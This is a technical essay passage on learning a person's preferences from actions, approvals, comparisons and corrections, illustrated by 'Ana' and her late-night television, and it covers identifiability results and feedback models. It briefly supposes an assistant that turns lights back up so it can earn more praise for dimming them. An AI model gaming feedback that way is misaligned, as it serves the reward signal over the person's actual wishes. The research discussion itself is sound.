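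The observer can partly check this by asking for approvals of several activities. If Ana's switch points for games are 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio is again two-thirds, as expected if she applies one weight when acting and another when approving, whatever the activity. If her switch points for reading novels are both 0.7, the ratio is 1, and the assumption of common weights is wrong. Her trouble may be with episodes and games that lead straight into the next round, rather than with impatience in general. Actions alone would not reveal this error, because the observer could fit a different k to each activity.

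Even a perfect match across activities wouldn't determine k, since doubling every k and halving both weights would still change nothing.

### Results from experts with different horizons

Researchers have studied a problem mathematically close to Ana's, in which several experts share a reward function but plan different distances ahead. The same mathematics would apply to one person who used different discount factors when acting and when approving, as long as her approvals were detailed enough to show what she would do if she followed them.

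Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that every expert is Boltzmann-rational and that the observer knows the discount factor and the amount of noise. Even then, one expert's policy is not enough to determine the reward function. With ten situations and three actions in each, a reward function contains 30 numbers, but the policy provides only 20 independent ones. The observer can assign any value to being in each of the ten situations and still find rewards that produce the observed policy.

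A second policy with a different discount factor can remove this freedom. Each choice depends on immediate and future rewards, and changing the discount factor changes only how much the future rewards count. Cao and colleagues prove that if the actions have sufficiently varied consequences, either the two policies determine the rewards up to a constant or no single reward function could produce both. If no reward function fitted both Ana's actions and her approvals, her acting and approving selves would have different reward functions, or the observer would have the wrong discount factors or the wrong model of how she chooses. Martin's assumption of fixed preferences would then be at least partly testable.

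They also warn that the equations may be sensitive to small errors in the estimated policies. This is likely to be a problem when the two discount factors are nearly equal. If Ana were almost as impatient when approving as when acting, a few careless answers could change the inferred rewards a great deal.

An observer would not normally know Ana's discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied this case with simulated experts in three small worlds. In the first, the experts chose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. In the second, they weighed a large reward against the risk of falling off a cliff. The third was a toy problem with a trade-off between the size of a reward and the chance of getting it. The researchers tried combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01 and checked whether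 any reward function could reproduce the experts' policies.

With two experts in the toy problem, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward function that fitted perfectly, and about 40 per cent of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. Ana's two switch points leave a similar ambiguity. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in all three worlds.

A third source would not do the same in the model of Ana's evenings, because it would add one equation but also one unknown weight. In the simulated worlds, a single discount factor governs rewards at many distances, so each expert adds more equations than unknowns. The result also depends on knowing the policies exactly. Yao and colleagues note that the more widely applicable of their two learning algorithms accepts approximate matches, which allows more solutions. Their other algorithm recovered the correct order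 of the discount factors but not their exact values. For Ana, the order would show only that she is more impatient when acting than when approving, which the switch points already show.

Even if an observer learns a person's rewards and discount factors, an assistant must still choose which discount factor to use. Suppose the observer learns that Ana's rewards for watching an episode are 4 tonight and −6 tomorrow, and that her approval reflects a discount factor of 0.9 while her actions reflect one of 0.5. Going to bed is better at 0.9 and watching is better at 0.5, so the assistant still doesn't know whether to start the episode.

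These results also assume that people discount exponentially, multiplying a reward's weight by the same factor for each extra day of delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* describes this assumption as a limitation of earlier work on what behaviour leaves undetermined. But Ana may discount hyperbolically, like the walker who gave in to doughnuts, giving a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + hd), where h is the strength of the bias.

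Suppose Ana gives her approval a day before the viewing, and the benefit of rest comes a day after it. When she acts, the relative weight on rest is 1/(1 + h). When she approves, both benefits are a day further off, and the weight is (1 + h)/(1 + 2h). For the first weight to be two-thirds of the second, h must be about 1.37, which makes k about 1.42. The link between the selectors now determines k, provided that Ana's preference is what she would choose without discounting. She also discounts the later benefit when she approves, so k is well above the 0.9 an observer would infer by trusting her approvals.

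The hyperbolic account also predicts that if the observer asks Ana a month ahead, her approval will switch at about 1.37, so she will approve of a 45-minute episode only if she loses less than 33 minutes of rest. If she still accepts losing 50 minutes, a single hyperbolic curve can't explain her answers.

### Errors in approval

Ana may be right to approve of early nights and lack the willpower for them, but her behaviour may also be the better guide to what she prefers. People may say they approve of early nights because responsible adults are supposed to, or because they like to think of themselves as responsible. Ana might enjoy her late episodes, have no trouble with the mornings, and still feel that she ought to disapprove of staying up.

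People tend to give survey answers that make a good impression, which is known as social desirability bias. For example, the share of people who tell pollsters they voted is higher than actual turnout. They are misreporting a fact rather than a preference, but the same motive could affect approvals.

Armstrong and Mindermann give other reasons to be wary of people's judgments about themselves. They cite Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig's (1983) work on a norm of even-handedness in surveys as evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. They also cite research by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) on the bias blind spot, people's partial blindness to their own biases. They therefore reject the shortcut of asking someone how rational they are and using the answer.

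The wording and setting of a question may also matter. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests in human studies whether an intervention can bring the preferences people express closer to the model that a learning algorithm assumes. If it can, an approval selector depends partly on how the questionnaire is designed. A designer who trained Ana to give tomorrow its full weight in her answers might make b_app easier to know, but would also make her answers a poorer guide to how she approves of things in ordinary life.

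Martin states that people discount the future more in their revealed preferences than in their stated ones, but he cites no study. The pattern is plausible, because hyperbolic discounting would produce it whenever people approve in advance and act in the moment. A desire to look responsible would also produce it. Evidence that people are more patient in what they approve of than in what they do would therefore support his claim that the sources differ, but not his claim that approval is usually less biased.

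How the gap changes with the length of an episode can sometimes help to explain it. Suppose Ana's actions are unbiased, so that k is 0.6, and disapproving of a late night makes her feel respectable, which is worth 15 minutes of viewing to her. She would then approve of a 45-minute episode only if she would lose less than 50 minutes of rest, just as before. A 20-minute episode separates the two explanations. If her approvals switch at a fixed ratio of 0.9, she should approve of losing up to 22 minutes of rest. If the feeling has a fixed value, she should approve of losing only up to about 8. But if its value grows in proportion to the rest she would lose, no episode can distinguish it from a weight of 1.5 on tomorrow.

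The observer could also change the audience. If Ana's approval switches at 0.9 when her sister is listening and at 0.7 when she answers anonymously, her sister's presence probably caused part of the original gap. This inference also needs a normative assumption, that who is listening does not affect whether Ana wants another episode. Most people would accept that more readily than any figure for b_app. But anonymity would not remove Ana's wish to look good to herself, and an audience can also affect actions. Ana goes to bed when her sister is staying, perhaps more to look good than to get sleep.

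### Biases that are harder to separate

Time is an unusually convenient case because both selectors weigh the same two things. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a person bidding for milk or dark chocolate in an auction where bidding honestly is the best strategy. Before each bid, an announcer mentions a random number, and the bids move towards it. The bidder may be anchored by the number, or may enjoy naming a price close to it. The words used to describe the chocolate cause a similar problem, because someone who prefers dark chocolate might bid more for milk if "sweet" sounds nicer to them than "sour". Armstrong constructs six combinations of preference and bias that all produce the same bids.

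Approval seems to help distinguish anchoring bias from a preference for matching numbers. An anchored bidder would probably disapprove of paying more because of a random number, while someone who enjoyed matching their bid to the number would probably approve. Armstrong considers a comparable test in which the bidder chooses the number. Someone who enjoys matching should choose a low number, so they can enjoy the match and pay less. An anchored bidder who knows about the bias should choose the price they would have bid anyway, and one who doesn't should choose at random.

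Armstrong argues that the test works only because we already assume much about people, including that they want money and use it fairly efficiently. The question about approval likewise assumes that people approve of their tastes and disapprove of their errors. He accepts that such assumptions are true of humans, but someone still has to give them to the machine.

Martin thought his method would help at least a little even in Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, where biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate. He made an exception for cases where preferences and beliefs change more than biases do between acting and approving. This exception is substantial because biases that affect action and approval equally create no gap between them. Any gap then comes from a change in what the person wants or believes, but a learner following Martin's rule would label it as bias.

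Martin singled out racial bias, among Armstrong's difficult examples, as one that differs between people's actions and what they approve of. An employer may favour white applicants while sincerely disapproving of discrimination, and the gap would then expose the bias in the hiring. But people are under strong pressure to say they oppose discrimination. Another employer may want to discriminate and disapprove only in public, and the records of what the two employers did and said could be identical. We would want a machine to stop both from discriminating, but in the second case because discrimination is wrong, not because the employer secretly prefers fairness.

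### The first experiment

Martin suggested comparing two existing methods to check that a useful gap exists before anyone builds a learner that uses it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a person's goal from the person's behaviour while trying to help, should recover revealed preferences. Reinforcement learning from human preferences, which trains a machine on people's judgments of its behaviour, should recover stated ones. If bias affects the two sources differently, the resulting machines should follow different policies. Martin also wanted to know how often such differences occur.

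Ana's switch points show why the frequency matters. Her actions and approvals conflict only when x/y is between 0.6 and 0.9. If x/y is spread evenly from 0 to 2 across her evenings, she watches on 70 per cent of nights and approves of watching on 55 per cent, so machines trained on the two sources would disagree about one night a week. If x/y is always between 1 and 2, she always watches and always approves, so the machines would never disagree, even though her selectors differ as much as before.

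A difference between the two policies could also come from the methods. They use different data and different models of human error, so they might disagree even about someone with no bias. Running both on a simulated person whose weights are equal would show how much disagreement to expect from the methods alone. The experiment would also have to collect Ana's actions and approvals for the same evenings, with the same information about how long each episode lasts. Otherwise the policies may differ because they were learned from different evenings.

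## How do choices, demonstrations and approval become evidence about one reward function?

To compare Ana's actions with her approvals, an observer needs an account of how each follows from what she wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offered a single account for almost every source. They treat whatever a person does, says or approves of as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person usually picks one with a high reward. They had robots in mind, but their formula applies equally well to Ana's evenings.

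### The choice model

Before using the formula, the observer has to specify a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set, written C, contains the options the person had. The grounding function, written ψ (psi), turns each option into the course of behaviour it stands for. The reward function scores evenings, so a button press has to be translated into an evening before it can be scored. When Ana presses "off", the grounding function might translate the press into an evening with a dark screen. If an option could stand for several courses of behaviour, Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of those courses.

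The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C

where r is the reward function and β the rationality coefficient. This is Boltzmann-rational choice again, extended to anything that an observer can translate into behaviour. If going to bed is worth 1 to Ana and watching is worth 0, a β of 1 means that she goes to bed with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. A β of 2 raises this to 0.88. A β of 0 would make her choice a coin toss, and a negative β would make her favour the option she wants less.

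Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rise in probability by assuming that a person settles for "good enough", so that the average reward of their choices falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy, which is the least predictable, so as to assume nothing else about the person. This gives the formula above, with exactly one β for each ε. For Ana's two options, the average shortfall is 0.27 when β is 1 and 0.12 when β is 2.

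The derivation is a good reason to use the formula if the observer knows only the average shortfall. It doesn't show that people's mistakes follow the formula. Ana's mistakes lean towards whatever has already started playing, and an observer who knew that would have a reason to use a different formula.

The observer learns from a choice by applying Bayes' rule, which shifts the odds towards the candidate reward functions under which the choice was more probable.

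When β is very large, the person always picks the best option, and each choice becomes a plain constraint: the chosen behaviour is at least as good as every alternative. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this version for demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections. They describe behaviour by a list of features Φ, such as minutes of viewing and minutes of rest, and the reward function by a list of weights w. Every source then yields inequalities of the form

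w · (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

The sources differ only in what the observer counts as rejected.

### What could the person have done instead?

In a comparison, the observer shows the person both options, so there is little doubt about the choice set. Each sketched evening stands for itself, so the grounding is trivial. But the answer gives information only about how the two options differ. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If both routes reach the goal and only one crosses the rug, a person's choice between them is evidence about the rug but not about the goal.

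A demonstration of a route around the rug is evidence about both the rug and the goal, because the person could have demonstrated a route that never reached the goal. The observer assumes that the person implicitly chose from every possible course of behaviour, although nobody listed the alternatives. When Ana goes through her evening routine, she passes up a phone call to her sister, a midnight walk and four more episodes of television. These alternatives make the demonstration informative, but the observer may be wrong about which ones were available. If the television was broken that evening, an hour spent reading is much weaker evidence of what she thinks of television.

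The set of options can also be too large to sum over. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that demonstrations naively require a large, possibly infinite, set of choices. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid listing whole courses of behaviour by treating a demonstration as a series of small choices. At each step, the probability of an action depends on its action value, the total reward from taking that action and then doing as well as possible. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, instead treat a demonstration as the winner of a comparison with random behaviour. That would be a weak test of which evening Ana prefers, because a sensible early night and a sensible evening of television would probably both beat an evening of random button presses.

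Switching a machine off is evidence about what a person wants because the person could have left it on. Jeon and colleagues interpret switching it off as choosing what the machine had done so far, followed by staying still for the rest of the time. They interpret doing nothing as choosing what the machine was about to do. If Ana stops an episode after ten minutes, she has preferred those ten minutes and a blank screen to the whole episode. Leaving it on is evidence that she wanted the rest, unless she had fallen asleep and wasn't choosing.

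Baur and colleagues interpret a stop differently. In their model, the chance of a stop grows as the machine's behaviour falls further short of the best it could have done:

chance of a stop now = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

where a larger λ (lambda) describes a less forgiving person, and older shortfalls may count for less. Say that λ is 0.1, and that each five minutes of a dull comedy falls short of Ana's best alternative by 1. If old shortfalls count in full, she has about a 10 per cent chance of stopping it in the first five minutes. If she is still watching by the third five minutes, the chance is 26 per cent. The two models can point to different preferences. If Ana stops the dull comedy because a better one is available, Jeon and colleagues' version counts this as evidence that she prefers a dark screen to the dull comedy. Baur and colleagues' version needs only the better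 comedy.

What an observer learns from a correction can depend heavily on the choice set. Suppose Ana moves her alarm from 7:00 to 7:30. If the set contains every time she could have chosen, 7:30 probably suits her better than 7:15 or 8:00. If it contains only the old time and the new one, the observer learns only that she prefers 7:30 to 7:00.

When the evidence is something a person said, the alternatives are the other things they could have said. If Ana tells an assistant "don't wake me before seven", it could obey by never waking her. But if she had meant that, she would probably have said "don't wake me". Jeon and colleagues make the same point about a robot that is told to keep out of the water and obeys by refusing to move.

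The model also covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet beside a paved path is still pristine, people have probably been choosing to walk around it, and a robot that arrives later can infer that it should too.

### Approval compared with what?

Approval usually needs such reconstruction too, because even when Ana says outright that something is good, she is judging it against some standard. Researchers have interpreted that standard in different ways.

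Jeon and colleagues suppose that a person can either reward or punish what a robot has just done. They ground reward in the robot's actual behaviour and punishment in the behaviour the person expected:

P(approve) = exp(β · r(actual)) / [exp(β · r(actual)) + exp(β · r(expected))]

Approval is therefore evidence that events went better than expected, or at least no worse.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat approval as a direct score. In their TAMER framework, a trainer watches a machine and gives positive or negative signals. The machine learns to predict the signal for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted signal. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the machine doesn't add up future approvals as it would add up rewards. Otherwise, an assistant that Ana praised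 for dimming the lights might turn them up again so that it could dim them and earn more praise.

A third interpretation measures approval against what the machine currently tends to do. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, developed a learning method called COACH on this basis. They model a trainer's signal as the advantage of an action:

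A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following the current policy from s onward. A positive signal means the action improves on the machine's usual behaviour, but a better action may exist.

A single approval can support opposite conclusions under these three interpretations. Imagine that an assistant has been switching off Ana's television at one in the morning. Tonight it announces that it will switch off at eleven, but it actually does so at midnight, and she approves. There are two candidate reward functions with even prior odds. If she likes early nights, switching off at eleven, midnight and one is worth 2, 1 and 0. If she likes late nights, the values are 0, 1 and 2. TAMER and COACH don't infer reward functions in this way themselves,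 but an observer can borrow their interpretations and use the choice formula, with β = 1, wherever there is something to compare midnight with:

| What approval means | Midnight compared with | Probability that she likes early nights |
|---|---|---|
| A direct score, as in TAMER | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Better than current behaviour, as in COACH | One o'clock | 0.73 |
| Better than expected, as in Jeon and colleagues | Eleven o'clock | 0.27 |

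If we read the approval as a direct score for midnight, it doesn't favour either candidate, because midnight is worth 1 under both. If we read it as a comparison, it suggests that earlier is better when the alternative is one o'clock, and that later is better when the alternative is the eleven o'clock she was expecting.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's approval depends on earlier behaviour. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward). Some dogs began with two bad runs straight through the green, some with two "alright" runs that avoided the green but took a detour, and some with two perfect runs. On the third run every dog took the detour. The average response to its first step was 9.8 after bad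 runs, −18.3 after alright runs and −10.8 after perfect ones.

The participants were judging the same step towards the same goal, so a fixed score for each action can't explain the difference between praise and punishment. The results don't fit the advantage formula neatly either. A dog that had taken the detour twice and took it again was doing no better or worse than usual, so under the formula its feedback should have been about zero. Perhaps participants expected the dog to have learned by then. That would fit Jeon and colleagues' interpretation, but expectations are hard to observe, and someone who can choose them afterwards can explain almost any response.

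If approval does depend on current behaviour, a teacher can reward an improvement and later punish the same action. Ana might praise the assistant for stopping at midnight when it usually stops at one, then complain about midnight once it has learned to stop at eleven. If the assistant treated her responses as fixed scores, they would seem contradictory. Under the advantage interpretation, both responses fit a preference for eleven over midnight and midnight over one. Praise should also fade as a good action becomes normal, because the action's advantage over normal behaviour shrinks to zero.

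A machine can unlearn a behaviour if its trainer gives weaker praise for it over time. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's estimate of how good staying was. Under COACH, any reward for staying would have strengthened the behaviour. The researchers designed the scenario to expose this problem, and one of them acted as trainer, but it shows that a machine that misinterprets approval can treat it as evidence against the approved behaviour.

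Knox and Stone had already conjectured that trainers raise their standards as a machine improves, and recommended learning methods that can adapt to changing feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses a variant of COACH under several kinds of feedback, including feedback equal to the advantage. This variety suggests that researchers still had not settled what a trainer's signal means.

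Recent systems still differ. Metz and colleagues take ratings from 1 to 10 as direct scores and fit the reward function to them by least squares, while treating comparisons and corrections as choices. Baur and colleagues assume that a person has a series of cutpoints and gives a higher rating each time the reward, plus some noise, passes another one. The cutpoints needn't be evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 may mean more than the step from 8 to 9. With only two ratings, approve and disapprove, their formula becomes

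P(approve) = exp(r) / [exp(r) + exp(cutpoint)]

which is Jeon and colleagues' formula with β = 1 and a fixed number in place of the reward of the expected behaviour. This small change matters. Ana's approval of midnight would again leave the odds even, because a fixed cutpoint doesn't move when the observer considers a different account of her tastes.

Approval of other people's actions adds a grounding problem. When Ana calls her friend's early night a good idea, the observer may take this as approval of an early night for Ana herself. But Ana may approve only because her friend starts work at six.

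### One likelihood for all the sources

Once every source has a choice set, a grounding function and a β, combining them is a matter of multiplication. Jeon and colleagues give the probability of n pieces of evidence as

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

where each factor is the choice formula for that piece of evidence. An observer can put a demonstration, three comparisons and an approval into the same product without first converting them all into ratings. Baur and colleagues use the same structure, with their own formulas for ratings and stops.

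One of the product's two assumptions is that a single reward function r underlies all the evidence, as Martin also assumed. If Ana's preferences change between acting and approving, the product will still return an answer, but that answer will be a single set of preferences somewhere between the two.

The other assumption is that errors are independent once r is known. If the observer knew what Ana wanted, learning that she slipped on Monday should not change the chance that she slips on Tuesday or gives a careless approval on Wednesday. Noise fits this assumption, but a bias such as a habit does not.

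Neither assumption requires the sources to be equally reliable. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that collects some demonstrations without guidance and others after drawing the person's attention to features the earlier ones left unclear. Simple pooling would treat both sets as equally informative. The proposed method keeps one reward function but gives each set its own rationality coefficient, which a designer must estimate or choose.

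This model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result by assuming most of the planner. Each selector has to follow the choice formula, so only its β is left open. The sign reversal is still possible, since negating r and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Assuming that β is positive for just one source fixes the direction of r, and that direction can then be used to interpret the other sources, provided the formula is right for all of them.

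### The kind of feedback as evidence

People who can give several kinds of feedback also choose which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues call this a "meta-choice" and model it with the same formula, using a separate coefficient β₀ for how well the person picks a type of feedback.

Say that an episode starts and Ana switches it off. There are two candidate reward functions with even prior odds. If she wants no more television, switching off now is worth 2, stopping at midnight 1 and the full episode 0. If she wants a little more, switching off is worth 1, stopping at midnight 2 and the full episode 0. With β = 1 and no alternative except letting the episode run, pressing "off" raises the probability that she wants no more to only 0.55. If she could also have told the assistant to stop at midnight, and the observer puts all three options in one choice set, the probability rises to 0.73. (Jeon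 and colleagues' own version has two stages, in which the person picks a type of feedback and then an option within it.)

They tested the two-stage version on a simulated robot heading for a goal near some lava. A simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was better. A robot that considered the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the path, and the robot could infer that reaching the goal mattered, because otherwise the person might have switched it off. In both layouts, a robot that accounted for the choice of feedback had lower regret in new environments than one that ignored it, and the advantage grew with β₀.

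The extra inference can also do harm. When the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random and the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot's beliefs became badly wrong and its regret was high. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption for people who choose feedback poorly. Ana may well press "off" because the button is within easy reach and the menu for setting a stopping time is four screens deep. Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include effort as well as reward, but the observer would then have to know how much she minds using the menu.

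Meta-choice also limits when we can assume independence. If an observer asks Ana for a comparison on Monday and a demonstration on Tuesday, she has no say in the type of feedback, so multiplying the two probabilities is reasonable. But if she can choose which to give, the option she passed up is also part of the evidence.

### Ten nights against one approval

The problem started with two records, one of Ana watching and one of her approving of sleep. The observer considers two reward functions and gives them even prior odds. In the first, she prefers sleep, so bed is worth 1 and watching 0. In the second, she prefers watching, so watching is worth 1 and bed 0. Her actions have a β of 1 and her approvals a β of 2, and the observer treats an approval of sleep as a choice of bed over watching.

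After one night of watching and one approval, the odds that she prefers sleep are

(0.27 / 0.73) × (0.88 / 0.12) = e⁻¹ × e² = e ≈ 2.7

which is a probability of 0.73. The approval wins because the observer considers it more reliable. After ten nights of watching and one approval, the odds are

e⁻¹⁰ × e² = e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003

and the probability is also about 0.0003. Each approval is worth two nights, so ten nights easily outvote it.

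If Ana preferred sleep and had an independent 27 per cent chance each night of slipping and watching instead, she would slip ten nights in a row about twice in a million attempts. That is unlikely enough to suggest another explanation, and the only one in this model is that she prefers watching. But if the next episode starts automatically every night and she slips for that same reason each time, the slips are not independent, and ten in a row would not be surprising.

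More data of both kinds may not help, because the observer's conclusion can depend on how often it asks for approval, even if the person stays the same. Suppose Ana watches on seven nights out of ten and approves of sleep whenever the observer asks. If the observer asks once every ten days, the logarithm of the odds that she prefers sleep changes by −7 + 3 + 2 = −2 every ten days, and after a month the probability that she prefers sleep is about 0.002. If the observer asks every day, the change is −7 + 3 + 20 = 16, and after ten days the observer is almost certain that she prefers sleep.

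Pooling therefore doesn't remove the bias in Ana's actions, but a model that includes the bias can. One such model adds 3 to the value of watching in the formula for her actions, to represent the pull of an episode that has already started, and leaves the formula for her approvals unchanged. She then watches with probability 0.88 if she prefers sleep and 0.98 if she prefers watching, so each night she watches is only weak evidence about her preference. Ten such nights and one approval give a probability of 0.71 that she prefers sleep, instead of 0.0003. Both the added 3 and the decision to apply it to her actions are normative assumptions. An observer who instead modelled her approvals as biased towards going to bed would conclude that she wants to watch television.

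## How much does each added source narrow the possible reward functions?

Suppose an observer knows exactly how Ana's preferences produce her actions, comparisons and approvals. This removes the unknown planner that caused the impossibility result. Even so, many reward functions may fit unlimited data from one source, which is called partial identifiability. A second source narrows the possibilities only if it rules out some of the reward functions that fit the first.

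In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what the main sources leave undetermined about a reward function by looking for changes to it that would not affect the data. If doubling all of Ana's rewards would not change what she does, no record of her actions can show whether they have been doubled.

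### Three changes that data can miss

Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If Ana always picks the best option, scaling has no effect on her choices. If she chooses noisily and the observer knows her β, the observer can detect scaling, because doubling the rewards makes her mistakes rarer. If the observer doesn't know β, they can't detect scaling, because halving β cancels out doubling the rewards.

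Potential shaping moves reward from one time to another. It assigns a number u to every situation and changes the reward for going from situation s to situation s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γu(s′) − u(s)

In the first example of Ana's evenings, an episode was worth 4, the tired morning after it was worth −6, and γ was 0.9. Let u be −6 for the tired morning and 0 for everything else. The episode is now worth 4 − 5.4 = −1.4, and the tired morning is worth −6 + 6 = 0. Watching scores −1.4 in total under both reward functions, so Ana behaves the same way under either. But under the original she enjoys television and hates being tired, while under the new one she mildly dislikes television and doesn't mind being tired.

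Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose Ana is equally likely to wake up tired or fine after a late episode. If watching is worth −6 when she wakes up tired and 2 when she wakes up fine, the average is −2. Swapping the two numbers gives the same average. Ana doesn't know at eleven how she will wake up, so only the average affects what she does.

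### What each source leaves open

With unlimited data from a single environment, and a known β wherever choices are noisy, the results of Skalse and colleagues come to this:

| Source | Scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational behaviour | Open | Open | Open |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Settled | Open | Open |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of behaviour | Settled | Open, except between starting points | Settled |
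| Noisy comparisons of any parts of them | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of them | Open | Settled | Settled |

(No source settles the reward for something that cannot happen.)

Perfectly rational behaviour is also consistent with any other change to the reward function that keeps the same actions best. If Ana always goes to bed when her sister is staying, we can't tell from her actions whether going to bed is slightly better for her than staying up or a thousand times better.

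Noisy comparisons can be more informative than error-free ones. How often Ana makes a mistake shows how far apart two options are in value, whereas error-free answers reveal only their order. Suppose she ranks stopping at eleven above midnight, and midnight above one. The values could be 3, 1 and 0, or 3, 2 and 0. An assistant choosing between a certain midnight finish and an even chance of eleven or one would need to know which, because the gamble is worth 1.5 in both cases, which is better than midnight in the first and worse in the second. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of noise would not provide it.

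Comparing parts of an evening resolves the ambiguity left by potential shaping, because Ana can judge the episode separately from the next morning. The episode alone is worth 4 under one reward function and −1.4 under the other. However, she would have to ignore the morning, which may be hard because she knows when her alarm will ring.

Two sources together leave fewer possible reward functions than either alone if each rules out a change to the reward that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which one source provides the exact expected total reward from each action, and the other provides the exact total reward of each complete course of behaviour. The first rules out potential shaping but allows redistribution, while the second rules out redistribution but still allows some potential shaping.

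Often only one of the two sources adds information to the other. If a change to Ana's rewards doesn't affect her noisy comparisons of complete evenings, it doesn't affect her noisily rational actions either. Someone with unlimited comparisons would therefore learn nothing more about her rewards from watching her in the same environment. Someone who had only watched her would still learn from comparisons, since she could compare an evening that left her tired with one that didn't. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to determine the rewards by collecting more kinds of feedback there.

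### An example with two weights

Suppose Ana's reward function has only two weights, w₁ for the value to her of an hour of viewing and w₂ for the value of an hour of rest. She can watch nothing and get 8 hours of rest, watch one hour-long episode and get 7.5, or watch two and get 6. Each pair of weights is a point on a plane. If she never makes mistakes, each choice between two evenings rules out the half of the plane on one side of a line through the origin. The remaining points form a wedge. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change her choices, so the wedge's angle measures how much uncertainty remains.

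Suppose Ana says she would rather watch nothing than two episodes. She gives up 2 hours of viewing for 2 hours of rest, so the weight on rest, w₂, must be at least the weight on viewing, w₁. This comparison alone leaves a 180-degree range of possible directions for the weight vector (w₁, w₂).

Now suppose she demonstrates an evening with one episode. This is at least as good as watching nothing, so w₁ is at least 0.5w₂, and at least as good as watching two episodes, so 1.5w₂ is at least w₁. The demonstration imposes both constraints at once, which leaves a narrow wedge of possible weights. The comparison adds how she ranks the two evenings she turned down, which the demonstration doesn't show.

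| Evidence | Value of an hour of rest, in hours of viewing | Angle left |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | At least 1, if she likes viewing at all | 180° |
| Demonstration | 0.67 to 2 | 30° |
| Both | 1 to 2 | 18° |
| Both, and a correction from two episodes to one | 1 to 2 | 18° |

The correction adds nothing because the demonstration has already shown that she prefers one episode to two.

Larian and colleagues measured such wedges of possible reward functions in a small grid world with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback at random, 100 times for each type. Demonstrations left the smallest wedge regardless of how many pieces were drawn. Comparisons came close only with about 15 or more pieces, while corrections and emergency stops stopped narrowing the wedge when it was still much larger.

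With unlimited feedback the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region. Larian and colleagues prove this provided that comparisons can reveal at least one ranking that the other type of feedback doesn't already imply. Demonstrations show only what is best from each starting point. Corrections give only comparisons between courses of behaviour that start from the same point, and a stop gives only a comparison between one course of behaviour and a shortened version of it. So demonstrations are the better source if Ana will answer five questions, but comparisons are better if she will answer thousands.

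### When ambiguity matters

An assistant doesn't need to know Ana's exact weights if the same action is best under all the remaining possibilities. On the night when a 45-minute episode would cost her an hour of rest, the demonstration alone doesn't tell the assistant what to do, because that hour could be worth anything from 40 to 120 minutes of viewing. The comparison raises the lower limit to 60 minutes, so going to bed is better whatever the exact value. But if an hour-long episode costs 40 minutes of rest, the lost rest is worth between 40 and 80 minutes of viewing, and the assistant can't tell from the same data which option is better.

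Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave only harmless ambiguity when a machine will act in the same environment where it learned. For instance, observing perfectly rational behaviour is enough to work out how to act perfectly rationally there. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they give only the order of the options, which may not settle a choice between gambles.

Ambiguity that was harmless can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose going to bed is worth 0 to Ana, and she buys blackout curtains that raise her chance of waking up fine after a late episode from 50 to 90 per cent. If watching is worth −6 when she wakes up tired and 2 when she wakes up fine, it is now worth 1.2 on average, so she should watch. If the two rewards are swapped, it is worth −5.2, so she should go to bed. Her behaviour before she had the curtains fits both cases, because watching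 was then worth −2 on average in either one.

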